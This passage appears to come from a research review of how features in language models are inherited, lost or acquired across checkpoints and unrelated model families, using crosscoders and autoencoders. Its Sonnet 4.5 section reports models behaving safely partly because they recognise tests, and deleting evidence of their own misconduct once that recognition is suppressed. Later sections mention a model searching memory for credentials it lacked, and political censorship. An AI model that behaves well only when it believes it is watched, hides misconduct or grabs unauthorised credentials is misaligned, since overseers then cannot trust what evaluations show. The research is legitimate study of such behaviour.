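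Retraining can reveal a mechanism that the other tests miss. The misaligned GPT-4o models, for example, regained most of their alignment after very little training. But fast recovery is evidence that a feature survived only if a model that never had the feature learns it more slowly. Suppose a fine-tune needs 20 training steps to refuse reliably again, while a sibling model whose training left out refusals needs 200. The fine-tune must then have kept something useful. If both need 20 steps, the fast recovery may only mean that refusal is easy to learn.

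By these standards, none of these cases is a demonstrated loss. The toxic neurons in GPT-2 still work when reactivated, and the fine-tuned models in Cao and colleagues' study still carry the information about harm. Neither team measured how quickly retraining would restore the old behaviour, and Cao and colleagues leave open whether the surviving information could help repair refusal.

### Dollo's law

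Biologists have long argued about whether lost traits can return. In 1893 the palaeontologist Louis Dollo proposed that organisms never return exactly to an earlier ancestral state. The usual genetic explanation is that when a species stops using a structure, natural selection no longer removes harmful mutations from the genes that build it. In 1994 Marshall, Raff and Raff estimated that a silenced gene has a significant chance of working again within about six million years, but practically none after ten million unless something else keeps it in use.

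The tree frog *Gastrotheca guentheri* appears to be an exception. It has true lower teeth, which the ancestors of modern frogs lost more than 200 million years ago. But most frogs still have upper teeth, so the genes for making teeth stayed in use.

Ordinary training text may similarly maintain the harm feature, even when training doesn't reward refusal, because a language model needs to recognise harm to follow news reports and crime novels. That would explain why Cao and colleagues found the feature intact in models that had mostly stopped refusing, but nobody has tested this explanation.

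Unused features in a model also don't decay as unused genes do, because weights don't mutate at random. Weights change only during training, and much of that training may not affect the feature. A short fine-tune is therefore unlikely to erase a feature just because the model has stopped using it. Long continued pre-training changes the weights far more, so it would be a better place to look for permanent loss.

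Dollo parsimony, which is based on Dollo's law, assumes that a complex trait can arise only once but can be lost many times. In the tree ((A,B),(C,D)), suppose that A and C refuse harmful requests while B and D don't. Fitch's algorithm scores two gains and two losses equally. Dollo parsimony allows only the two losses, which implies that the original model refused. The assumption may suit a model's representation of harm, which develops over long pre-training, but it suits refusal poorly because developers can add refusal to each fine-tune separately with a short round of training.

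## One model followed through its training checkpoints

Saving a model at many points during training makes it easier to tell whether a feature was lost, silenced or never there. Each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before, so a training run is a lineage with no branches and, if the saves are frequent, no missing ancestors. If a feature is absent at step 4,000 and present at step 5,000, researchers know it appeared somewhere in those thousand steps, without relying on parsimony or assumed rates of gain and loss.

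A series of closely spaced checkpoints also gives the strongest evidence that one direction descends from another, because it can link the two even when they no longer look alike. Few published studies come close to having such a series, and the one that matters most for safety compares only two checkpoints.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 early and late in post-training

Anthropic audited the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025, and believes this was the first such audit of a leading model. The model's *System Card* (2025) reports that the researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a post-training checkpoint and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other checkpoints. They then ran an early post-training checkpoint and the final model on several sets of prompts, averaged each latent's activation over all tokens,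 and ranked the latents by how much the average differed between the two.

Four of the sets test for misalignment. The "honeypots" are invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The other three concern blackmail, research sabotage and financial crimes. The table shows where four latents ranked among the ten largest increases on each set.

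| Latent | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

The honeypot column is the most informative because the researchers measured activations only on the prompts. On the other sets they also included the model's answers, so a latent for fake content might just have responded to the model's own remark that the scenario was a test. However, the honeypots closely resemble scenarios used in training, so the model may have learned to recognize that kind of scenario rather than tests in general.

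Activations barely changed on random pre-training documents but changed a lot on ordinary chat prompts, mostly in latents for conversation format. The top-ten lists for the misalignment tests also included latents for colons in structured data, word fragments and sexual role-play. An auditor could not have identified which latents mattered from the ranking alone.

Some latents became less active. The most notable decreases on the misalignment tests were in a latent for mystical-sounding, often harmful AI characters and a latent for jailbreak prompts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes these decreases as a sign that the model's alignment really improved.

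A comparison of outputs pointed the same way. The researchers generated text from exaggerated scores for each possible next token,

exaggerated score = final score + α × (final score − earlier score).

With α = 1, a token that scores 1 in the earlier model and 3 in the final model scores 5 in the exaggerated model. The exaggerated model's outputs described the honeypots as tests more often than the final model's did, and often sooner.

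### Suppressing the signs of a test

To test whether these representations affected behaviour, the researchers subtracted directions from the final model's activations at every token. They tried 14: the four latents in the table, six more found in other ways, and four differences between contrasting prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real.

| Test | Answers that mention a test, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with a direction suppressed |
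|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, every direction reduced mentions of a test. Ten random latents reduced them less and caused no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour was not just the result of disturbing the model. This control is fair for the ten chosen latents, which had the same length as the random ones, but less conclusive for the four directions taken from differences between prompts, because those directions varied in length.

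In one honeypot, the model plays an assistant that has leaked a company's techniques to students and could delete the files before a compliance scan. It normally refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction associated with being tested, it deleted the files. The model may therefore have refused partly because it recognized the test, even though it never said so. But with the direction suppressed, it wrote no reasoning about whether it should delete the files, which is unusual for misaligned answers, so the steering may also have impaired its reasoning.

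The researchers repeated the experiment on an earlier checkpoint, which mentioned tests less often and occasionally misbehaved without steering. Suppression increased misbehaviour more in this checkpoint than in the final model. On the honeypots, steering with some directions raised the checkpoint's misbehaviour rate above that of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4 (about 11%). The final model never exceeded that rate. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains part of the improvement during training, and that the rest is independent of test recognition.

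They also looked at natural variation, using 1,000 answers from the earlier checkpoint. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the activations of the four latents were slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned. These latents account for only a small part of the differences between answers.

### Inherited recognition, made more salient

Anthropic suggests that the model may have been able to recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that further training made this recognition more salient. In support, it cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that the model was not especially good at identifying tests when asked, compared with earlier models. On this reading, the final model inherited the feature from earlier checkpoints and training amplified it.

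The evidence fits that reading but is incomplete. The early checkpoint had already been through some post-training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the base model had the feature. The autoencoder came from a single checkpoint and could easily miss a feature that arose later. Anthropic also can't rule out that some of the directions mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, in which case subtracting them would remove both. It considers this unlikely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the text that activates the latents is about good or bad conduct.

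Anthropic found no deception-related latents among those that changed notably, though it says these experiments are far from conclusive. It suspects that recognising a test simply makes ethical principles more salient to the model.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published two months later, repeated the analysis with a different result. The model mentioned tests more often as training went on, and ended at about the same level as Sonnet 4.5. But the latents for evaluation awareness that Anthropic monitored did not increase substantially. The two findings need not conflict, since Anthropic monitored the latents on transcripts from reinforcement learning rather than on the misalignment tests. On those tests, a latent for narrative prose had the second-largest increase in two of three sets. Anthropic says it is unclear what this means, but that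 the model may have come to treat the scenarios as stories.

Suppressing evaluation awareness also had less effect on Opus 4.5. It modestly increased misbehaviour in automated audits, but random latents also did so to a lesser extent. Results did not change on two of three other misalignment tests.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview casts more doubt on rankings by activation. The causal effects of individual latents often changed during post-training, and the researchers found no clear correlation between a latent's effect and how much its activation had shifted. In one transcript, the model was searching a computer's memory for credentials it did not have. Weakening a latent for unsafe code made the model pursue the task by ordinary means, while strengthening it made the model refuse the task as unsafe. Both changes reduced the search, so a rise in this latent's activation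 wouldn't show whether the model had become more dangerous.

That card also compares the final model with its pretrained base model. Both models continued transcripts that had been cut off just before a misaligned action. The final model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often than the base model, but it was modestly less likely to deceive or act destructively. Many of these faults were therefore possible before post-training, though the text before the cut may have nudged the base model towards them.

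Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

### Dating a feature in pre-training

None of these comparisons shows when a feature first appeared. To find out, researchers have used small open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pre-training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 of the 154 published checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each latent therefore has 32 directions, one per checkpoint.

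Researchers can tell when a feature appeared from the length of its latent's direction at each checkpoint, because the sparsity penalty keeps that length near zero at checkpoints that lack the feature. Suppose the length is 0.02 at step 512, 0.4 at step 1,000 and 1.0 at step 5,000. The feature then appeared between steps 512 and 1,000, using the cut-off of 0.3 that Ge and colleagues use to measure how long features last.

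To check this measure, they trained probes at each checkpoint to predict when a latent was active. The probes had smaller errors when the latent's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error. This supports the measure well, although the probes' labels came from the crosscoder itself. The date may still be somewhat late, because the penalty can suppress a feature while it is weak.

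Most latents fell into two groups. Some were present in the random initial weights, dipped around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the models had mainly been learning how common each token is and which tokens follow which. Pythia has no published checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so this change can't be dated more precisely. Late in training, the selected checkpoints are nearly 14,000 steps apart.

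Once formed, most features were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum, because a feature that appears at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present in only 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%. Features seem to have rarely been lost in this run.

Simple features tended to come first. Latents that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and latents that help continue a repeated sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But in a sample of 100 latents, the correlation between a latent's complexity, as rated by a language model, and when its strength peaked was only 0.31. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also reports that features emerge at clear thresholds in training time and model size.

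A behaviour can persist while the features behind it change. Ge and colleagues estimated which latents helped the smaller Pythia choose the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Each of three latents for phrases that come between subject and verb was the most important at a different stage of training. A grammar test alone would have shown one continuous ability.

### Features that matter, fade and return

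Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured importance directly. They trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time from Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They chose checkpoints around sudden changes in accuracy or activations. In Pythia, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% (chance level) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training.

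For each latent, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. Its score at a checkpoint is

|effect at that checkpoint| / sum of |effect| over all the checkpoints.

The table gives the scores of four Pythia latents.

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
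| The word or syllable "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for particular pieces of words gave way to broader grammatical categories, and this continued after accuracy had levelled off. The second row shows why intermediate checkpoints are valuable. Someone who compared only the first and last would conclude that the model had kept using the "man" latent throughout, but at 4 billion tokens it had almost no effect on the task. (The latent may still have been active then. The score measures its use in one task, not its presence.)

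In BLOOM, early latents were often specific to one language, and Bayazit and colleagues describe them as merging into latents shared by several languages. A crosscoder can't show this merging directly, because each latent has the same pattern of activity at every checkpoint. It would instead show several latents fading while another grew, and a simple count would record several losses and one gain.

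### What outsiders lack

Outside researchers could do this work because the developers of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM published their checkpoints, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Sonnet 4.5 comparison.

Results from a single checkpoint can mislead. When the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.5 without written reasoning, the model mentioned being tested in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that this gap had largely closed by the end of training.

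Computing power is less of an obstacle for small models. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder on two checkpoints of a billion-parameter model takes six hours on one data-centre chip, and that three checkpoints take twelve. The computing power needed grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, and they expect difficulties above seven billion parameters. Somebody also has to interpret the results. According to a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax. The post describes reducing this number by training an autoencoder on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. If 100 latents are active on each of 500 tokens, this reduces 50,000 activations to 100.

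### When the direction and the meaning both change

Even a complete set of checkpoints isn't enough to establish whether a feature has stayed the same. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) followed latents through checkpoints of a Pythia model with a series of autoencoders. Some latents kept their meaning, some came to respond to a group of related words, and some shifted to a different main meaning. Suppose a latent at first responds to the word "exam", later to any mention of testing, and finally to any scenario that seems staged. A label written for the first version would be wrong for the last, even though each version closely resembles the one before it.

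Ge and colleagues found that the latents' directions before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to their directions after it. From then on, the directions turned more slowly and stayed recognisably similar to the end of training. The early change may not be a real rotation, because latents that formed around step 1,000 had very short directions before then, which may be little more than noise.

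Of the two main tools, a crosscoder can follow a feature whose direction turns, but tends to split one whose meaning shifts. The other, a single autoencoder applied to every checkpoint, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, keeps each latent's direction fixed but lets the text that activates it change. A feature that only rotates can therefore seem to grow stronger. If its strength is always 4 but it begins 60 degrees away from the autoencoder's direction and ends aligned with it, the measured activation rises from 2 to 4. Stable reconstruction error makes this unlikely for most of Sonnet 4.5's latents, but can't rule it out for any particular four latents.

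Stage-wise diffing retrains the dictionary at each step, so a feature's direction and the text that activates it can both change, but a latent may no longer represent the same feature even if it keeps the same number. Researchers would need to record a feature's direction, the text that activates it and its causal effect separately at every checkpoint. A feature could then count as inherited throughout, even if its effect changed halfway.

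## Llama, Qwen and other models without a common parent

Researchers can use checkpoints to date a feature within one lineage, but they need a model from outside the lineage to tell whether the feature is unusual. Biologists similarly use an outgroup, a species related to the group they are studying but not part of it. The platypus lays eggs, while humans and kangaroos bear live young. Birds and most reptiles also lay eggs, so egg-laying is probably the older state, and live birth arose within the mammals.

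An unrelated language model is a weaker outgroup than reptiles are for mammals, because it shares no ancestor with the models being studied. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each started from their own random weights, so Llama can't be used to infer what Qwen's ancestors were like. Comparing the two can still help show whether a feature is widespread or peculiar to Qwen's lineage.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) used outside models this way to study political censorship in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 censored many of the prompts in an existing collection on subjects sensitive in China. But OpenAI's o3-mini also refused about 83% of them, because many asked for something harmful. Anyone who tested R1 alone could therefore have mistaken ordinary safety refusals for censorship. To avoid this, the researchers built a new collection of about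 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and that none of three outside models flagged as unsafe.

### A dictionary with reserved sections

Comparing the internals of unrelated models is harder than comparing their answers. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken adapt the crosscoder to compare internals.

Comparing activations across these models first required matching their tokens, because one tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token and another may split it into "198" and "9". The matching algorithm compares the text of the next token in each model. If the two differ, it adds tokens to the shorter one until they match, then keeps only the activation at the last token in each model. It aligned 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts for Llama and Qwen. Most of the failures were conversations with unusual symbols or quotation marks.

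The second problem is that an ordinary crosscoder is biased toward shared features. Suppose a dictionary entry could learn either a Qwen-only feature with strength 4 or a shared feature with strength 3 in each model. The Qwen-only feature would remove 4² = 16 units of squared error and the shared one would remove 3² + 3² = 18, so the entry would learn the shared feature.

The new tool, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, divides the dictionary into three parts. For models A and B, it rebuilds the activations as

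rebuilt A = A-only latents + shared latents,

rebuilt B = B-only latents + shared latents,

and training minimises the sum of the two squared errors, plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped activating. If the entry in the example is reserved for Qwen, the common feature can remove only 9 units there, and Qwen's own feature wins.

The tool's main weakness is that it can label a shared feature as exclusive to Qwen. This follows from the same arithmetic. Once the reserved entries have covered Qwen's own features, any leftover entries can still reduce the error by learning shared features, because removing 9 units of error is better than removing none.

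Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on simulated activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The new crosscoder recovered more of these exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives. Some were concepts the two models shared, and others matched no known concept. The researchers accept the extra false positives because an auditor can test and discard them but can't investigate a feature the tool never found.

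The dictionary for the real models was trained on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. It had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model, and explained 81.7% of the variance, the same as an ordinary crosscoder.

### The exclusivity score

The design prevents a latent in Qwen's section from having a direction in Llama, so the latent's relative decoder norm is not evidence that Llama lacks the feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken developed an exclusivity score to test this separately.

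1. They train a linear map (plus a constant) that converts one model's activations into the other's as accurately as possible, without using the crosscoder.
2. They use the map to translate a latent's direction into the other model.
3. They steer each model with its own version of the direction, at a range of strengths, on open-ended prompts such as "Tell me something".
4. Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

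If both models start to talk about the same subject, the similarity is 5 and the exclusivity score is 1. The reserved latents' exclusivity scores were concentrated at 5, but many more latents scored 1 among the ordinary crosscoder's 500 most extreme for each model.

A score of 5, the maximum, doesn't establish that the other model lacks the feature. One latent made Llama describe a resort on floating islands. It scored 5 because the translated direction made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user". Qwen's training data almost certainly included text about islands, so the more likely explanation is that the map translated the direction badly. Other latents with the maximum score concern hiking trails, leap years and the phrase "building materials". Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that one model has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other. The other model may represent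 the same concept differently.

Safety features give more reason to doubt that the latents in each section are exclusive to one model. Claude flagged 251 interpretable latents in Qwen's section and 351 in Llama's as potentially important. Most concerned general dangers such as violence, hacking and sexual content, and similar latents often appeared in both sections. For instance, both had latents for attempts to bypass safety rules. Because the two models refused such requests in similar ways, a researcher who treated these latents as exclusive could mistake one shared feature for two lineage-specific ones.

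### Political and copyright features

The researchers compared two pairs of chat models: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A few latents corresponded to clear differences in the models' behaviour.

| Model | Latent | When amplified | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese Communist Party alignment | Defends the government | Discusses Tiananmen Square, which it normally refuses to do |
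| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | American exceptionalism | Asserts American superiority | No notable effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Treats a sandwich recipe as copyrighted | Attempts to write out song lyrics |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Chinese Communist Party alignment | Defends the government | Gives less censored answers |

The last column shows whether a model's normal answers depend on its latent. Qwen's answers did, but suppressing Llama's latent changed little, so there is no sign that Llama's normal answers about the United States depend on it.

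The researchers measured the political effects of each latent on 30 prompts. Amplifying a latent steadily increased the behaviour in its own model while the answers stayed coherent, but the translated direction had almost no effect in the other model. They also checked whether the latents represented propaganda or national pride in general. With its political latent amplified, Qwen brought up the Communist Party in answers about other countries. When asked to describe Italy, Llama described the United States instead, though this required amplifying the latent to five times its highest observed activation, and the answer was very repetitive.

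The evidence for the copyright latent is less clear. Suppressing it reduced refusals on 30 requests for well-known texts, but coherence fell sharply and the model mostly made up the lyrics. Some of the drop in refusals may reflect general damage to the model. However, this is the only main finding that the researchers describe as a surprise. They were already looking for political features because of earlier work on DeepSeek.

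The tool also finds some features more reliably than others. In five training runs with Llama and Qwen (three with 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model, and one each with 3% and 1%), the broad Chinese political latent appeared every time and the American exceptionalism latent four times. Narrower latents for Taiwan and for Hong Kong's political status appeared in two runs each. Since the models were the same in every run, a latent's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the feature doesn't exist.

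### Inherited from Qwen or acquired from DeepSeek

Anthropic presents the political latent in the DeepSeek model as a replication of the one in Qwen. The result shows that the tool can find such a feature twice, but the two models are not independent evidence for reconstructing inheritance. DeepSeek says it made DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B by training Qwen3 8B Base on reasoning written by its much larger model DeepSeek-R1-0528. The DeepSeek model and the chat model Qwen3-8B are therefore siblings, although the DeepSeek model's name suggests that Qwen3-8B is its parent.

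Both siblings may have inherited the feature from Qwen3 8B Base. Or the base model may have lacked it, and the siblings gained it separately, one from Alibaba's chat training and the other from DeepSeek's outputs.

Inheritance is the more parsimonious explanation because it requires no changes after the base model, while separate gains require two. Its probability depends on how readily Chinese developers add the feature, and nobody knows the true rates of gain and loss. If the base model was equally likely to have or lack the feature, and gains and losses each have a 10% chance, the probability of inheritance is 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or 99%. If developers instead add the feature 90% of the time when it is missing and lose it 2% of the time, the probability is 0.98² / (0.98² + 0.9²), or 54%.

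Earlier DeepSeek models give conflicting evidence on whether the company's outputs carry the trait. Naseh and colleagues tested six smaller models, four built from Qwen models and two from Llama models, that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples from the original R1. These models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts that R1 censored. The Qwen-based models censored barely more than the Llama-based ones, so neither the parent models nor R1 seems to have passed on much of the censorship.

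Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. They searched for topics that the model refused to discuss and found that it censored criticism of the Chinese Communist Party. It often refused without reasoning first, as R1 does when it censors an answer. The original Llama doesn't write out reasoning before it answers, so this behavior probably came from DeepSeek's outputs. Naseh and colleagues tested the same kind of 70-billion-parameter Llama, but it censored only 0.15% of their prompts. Different prompts and definitions of censorship may explain some of this large gap.

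The trait can also survive an attempt to remove it. Perplexity fine-tuned a version of the 70-billion-parameter model to stop the censorship, and it then seemed largely uncensored. But when Rager and colleagues tested a copy with its weights compressed to eight bits, refusals in line with the party's positions returned, so fine-tuning had apparently suppressed the trait without removing it.

A model can learn the habit from very few examples. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 chat model on them. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new prompts about Taiwan. So a small number of political answers among DeepSeek's outputs could have been enough, though a Qwen chat model may have been unusually easy to train this way. Subliminal learning is a less likely explanation, because it seems to require that the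 teacher and student share an origin, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 doesn't descend from Qwen.

The most useful next step would be to examine Qwen3 8B Base, which anyone can download. Its coordinates should largely match those of its two descendants, so researchers could look for both political directions in it at the same layer. They could also compare the two directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken found them with separate dictionaries and don't report how similar the directions are.

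The base model will probably have part of the feature. Qwen's latent activates most strongly on text about human rights, dissent and the persecution of activists, so it may represent a sensitive subject rather than a political position. Any model trained on news reports is likely to represent that subject. As with harm and refusal, researchers should record the representation of the subject separately from its link to censored answers. To test the link, they could steer the base model and see whether its answers become more favourable to the government.

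If the base model has only the representation, two new fine-tunes would help to show where the link came from.

| Starting model | Trained on DeepSeek-R1-0528's outputs | Trained on outputs from a model without the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B Base | The existing DeepSeek model, which has the link | The link appears if Qwen's base model is enough |
| Llama 3.1 8B base model | The link appears if DeepSeek's outputs are enough | No link expected |

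If both new models censored their answers, either Qwen's representation or DeepSeek's examples would be enough to produce the trait. If neither model did, the trait might require both. Researchers could also search DeepSeek's training examples for political answers, but DeepSeek would have to release them.

### Persona directions that work in both Llama and Qwen

Unrelated models can also represent the same trait in corresponding ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked that the shared part of their dictionary matched Llama to Qwen by using it to translate three persona directions they had found in Llama without the crosscoder. These directions were for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour.

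To translate each persona direction from Llama to Qwen, they took the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged those latents' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. For example, two latents with similarities of 0.4 and 0.2 and Qwen directions of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give (0.67, 0.33), which would then be rescaled to the original length.

The translated directions had recognisably similar effects in Qwen. The sycophantic one made it flatter the user, and the hallucinating one made it invent Nobel Prize winners, as Llama had. The evil one had somewhat different effects, making Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative. No single latent closely matched any persona direction (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38). The evil persona, for instance, combined latents for sadistic violence, manipulation and prompts that try to bypass safety rules. Llama and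 Qwen therefore seem to have similar components for these personas. The evidence is sample answers rather than success rates, so it is hard to judge how reliably the translation works.

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, compared ten directions, including refusal, sycophancy and toxicity, across five families of chat models. They ran the same 300 reference prompts through every model and described each direction by its cosine similarity to the model's activation on each prompt. This gave each direction a list of 300 numbers that they could compare across models. Directions for the same behaviour had an average similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but 0.19 between those four and Gemma.

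The 0.79 is probably somewhat high, because Kim and Han chose the layer in each model that made the families most alike. Some directions may also reflect differences between datasets. The toxicity direction contrasts toxic comments with news articles, which differ in much more than toxicity. The directions were still useful for steering. Kim and Han averaged them over several families and rebuilt the average in a family they had left out, without any examples of the behaviour from that model. Steering with a rebuilt refusal direction raised refusal rates by up to 46 percentage points.

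None of the five families descends from another, so inheritance can't explain why four of them match and Gemma doesn't. Kim and Han attribute the similarity to training on large collections of text with similar statistical patterns. Representations of cruelty and flattery help any model predict stories, arguments and advertisements, so on this view unrelated models develop similar persona directions independently. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports an origin in pre-training for two unrelated open models, OLMo-3 and the Swiss model Apertus-8B. In both, persona directions emerged early in pre-training, and directions from early checkpoints could generally still steer the finished chat models. The evil direction in Apertus was an exception. When taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens, it had almost no effect on the chat model.

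Models can also acquire traits from text that other models wrote, much as horizontal gene transfer passes genes between organisms that are not parent and offspring. During one of Jiralerspong and Bricken's steering tests, Qwen3-8B described itself as a language model trained by OpenAI, presumably because its training data included text written by or about ChatGPT. If Llama's training data contained similar text, the two models could have learned the same style of flattery from a common source.

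To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could pre-train small models on collections of text that don't overlap, with and without text written by chatbots. If similar persona directions appeared without the chatbot text, ordinary human writing would be enough to produce them. If they appeared only when chatbot text was included, transfer from other models would be the more likely explanation.

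Similar directions in unrelated models may have different effects. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) measured a refusal direction in each of five families. In every model, a weaker signal along this direction predicted that the model would carry out a harmful request using software tools, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. But removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful text requests in Command-R, Mistral and Llama, and increased them in Qwen and Gemma. An auditor who uses a refusal direction from another family therefore needs to test its effect in the new model, even if it detects harmful requests equally well in both.
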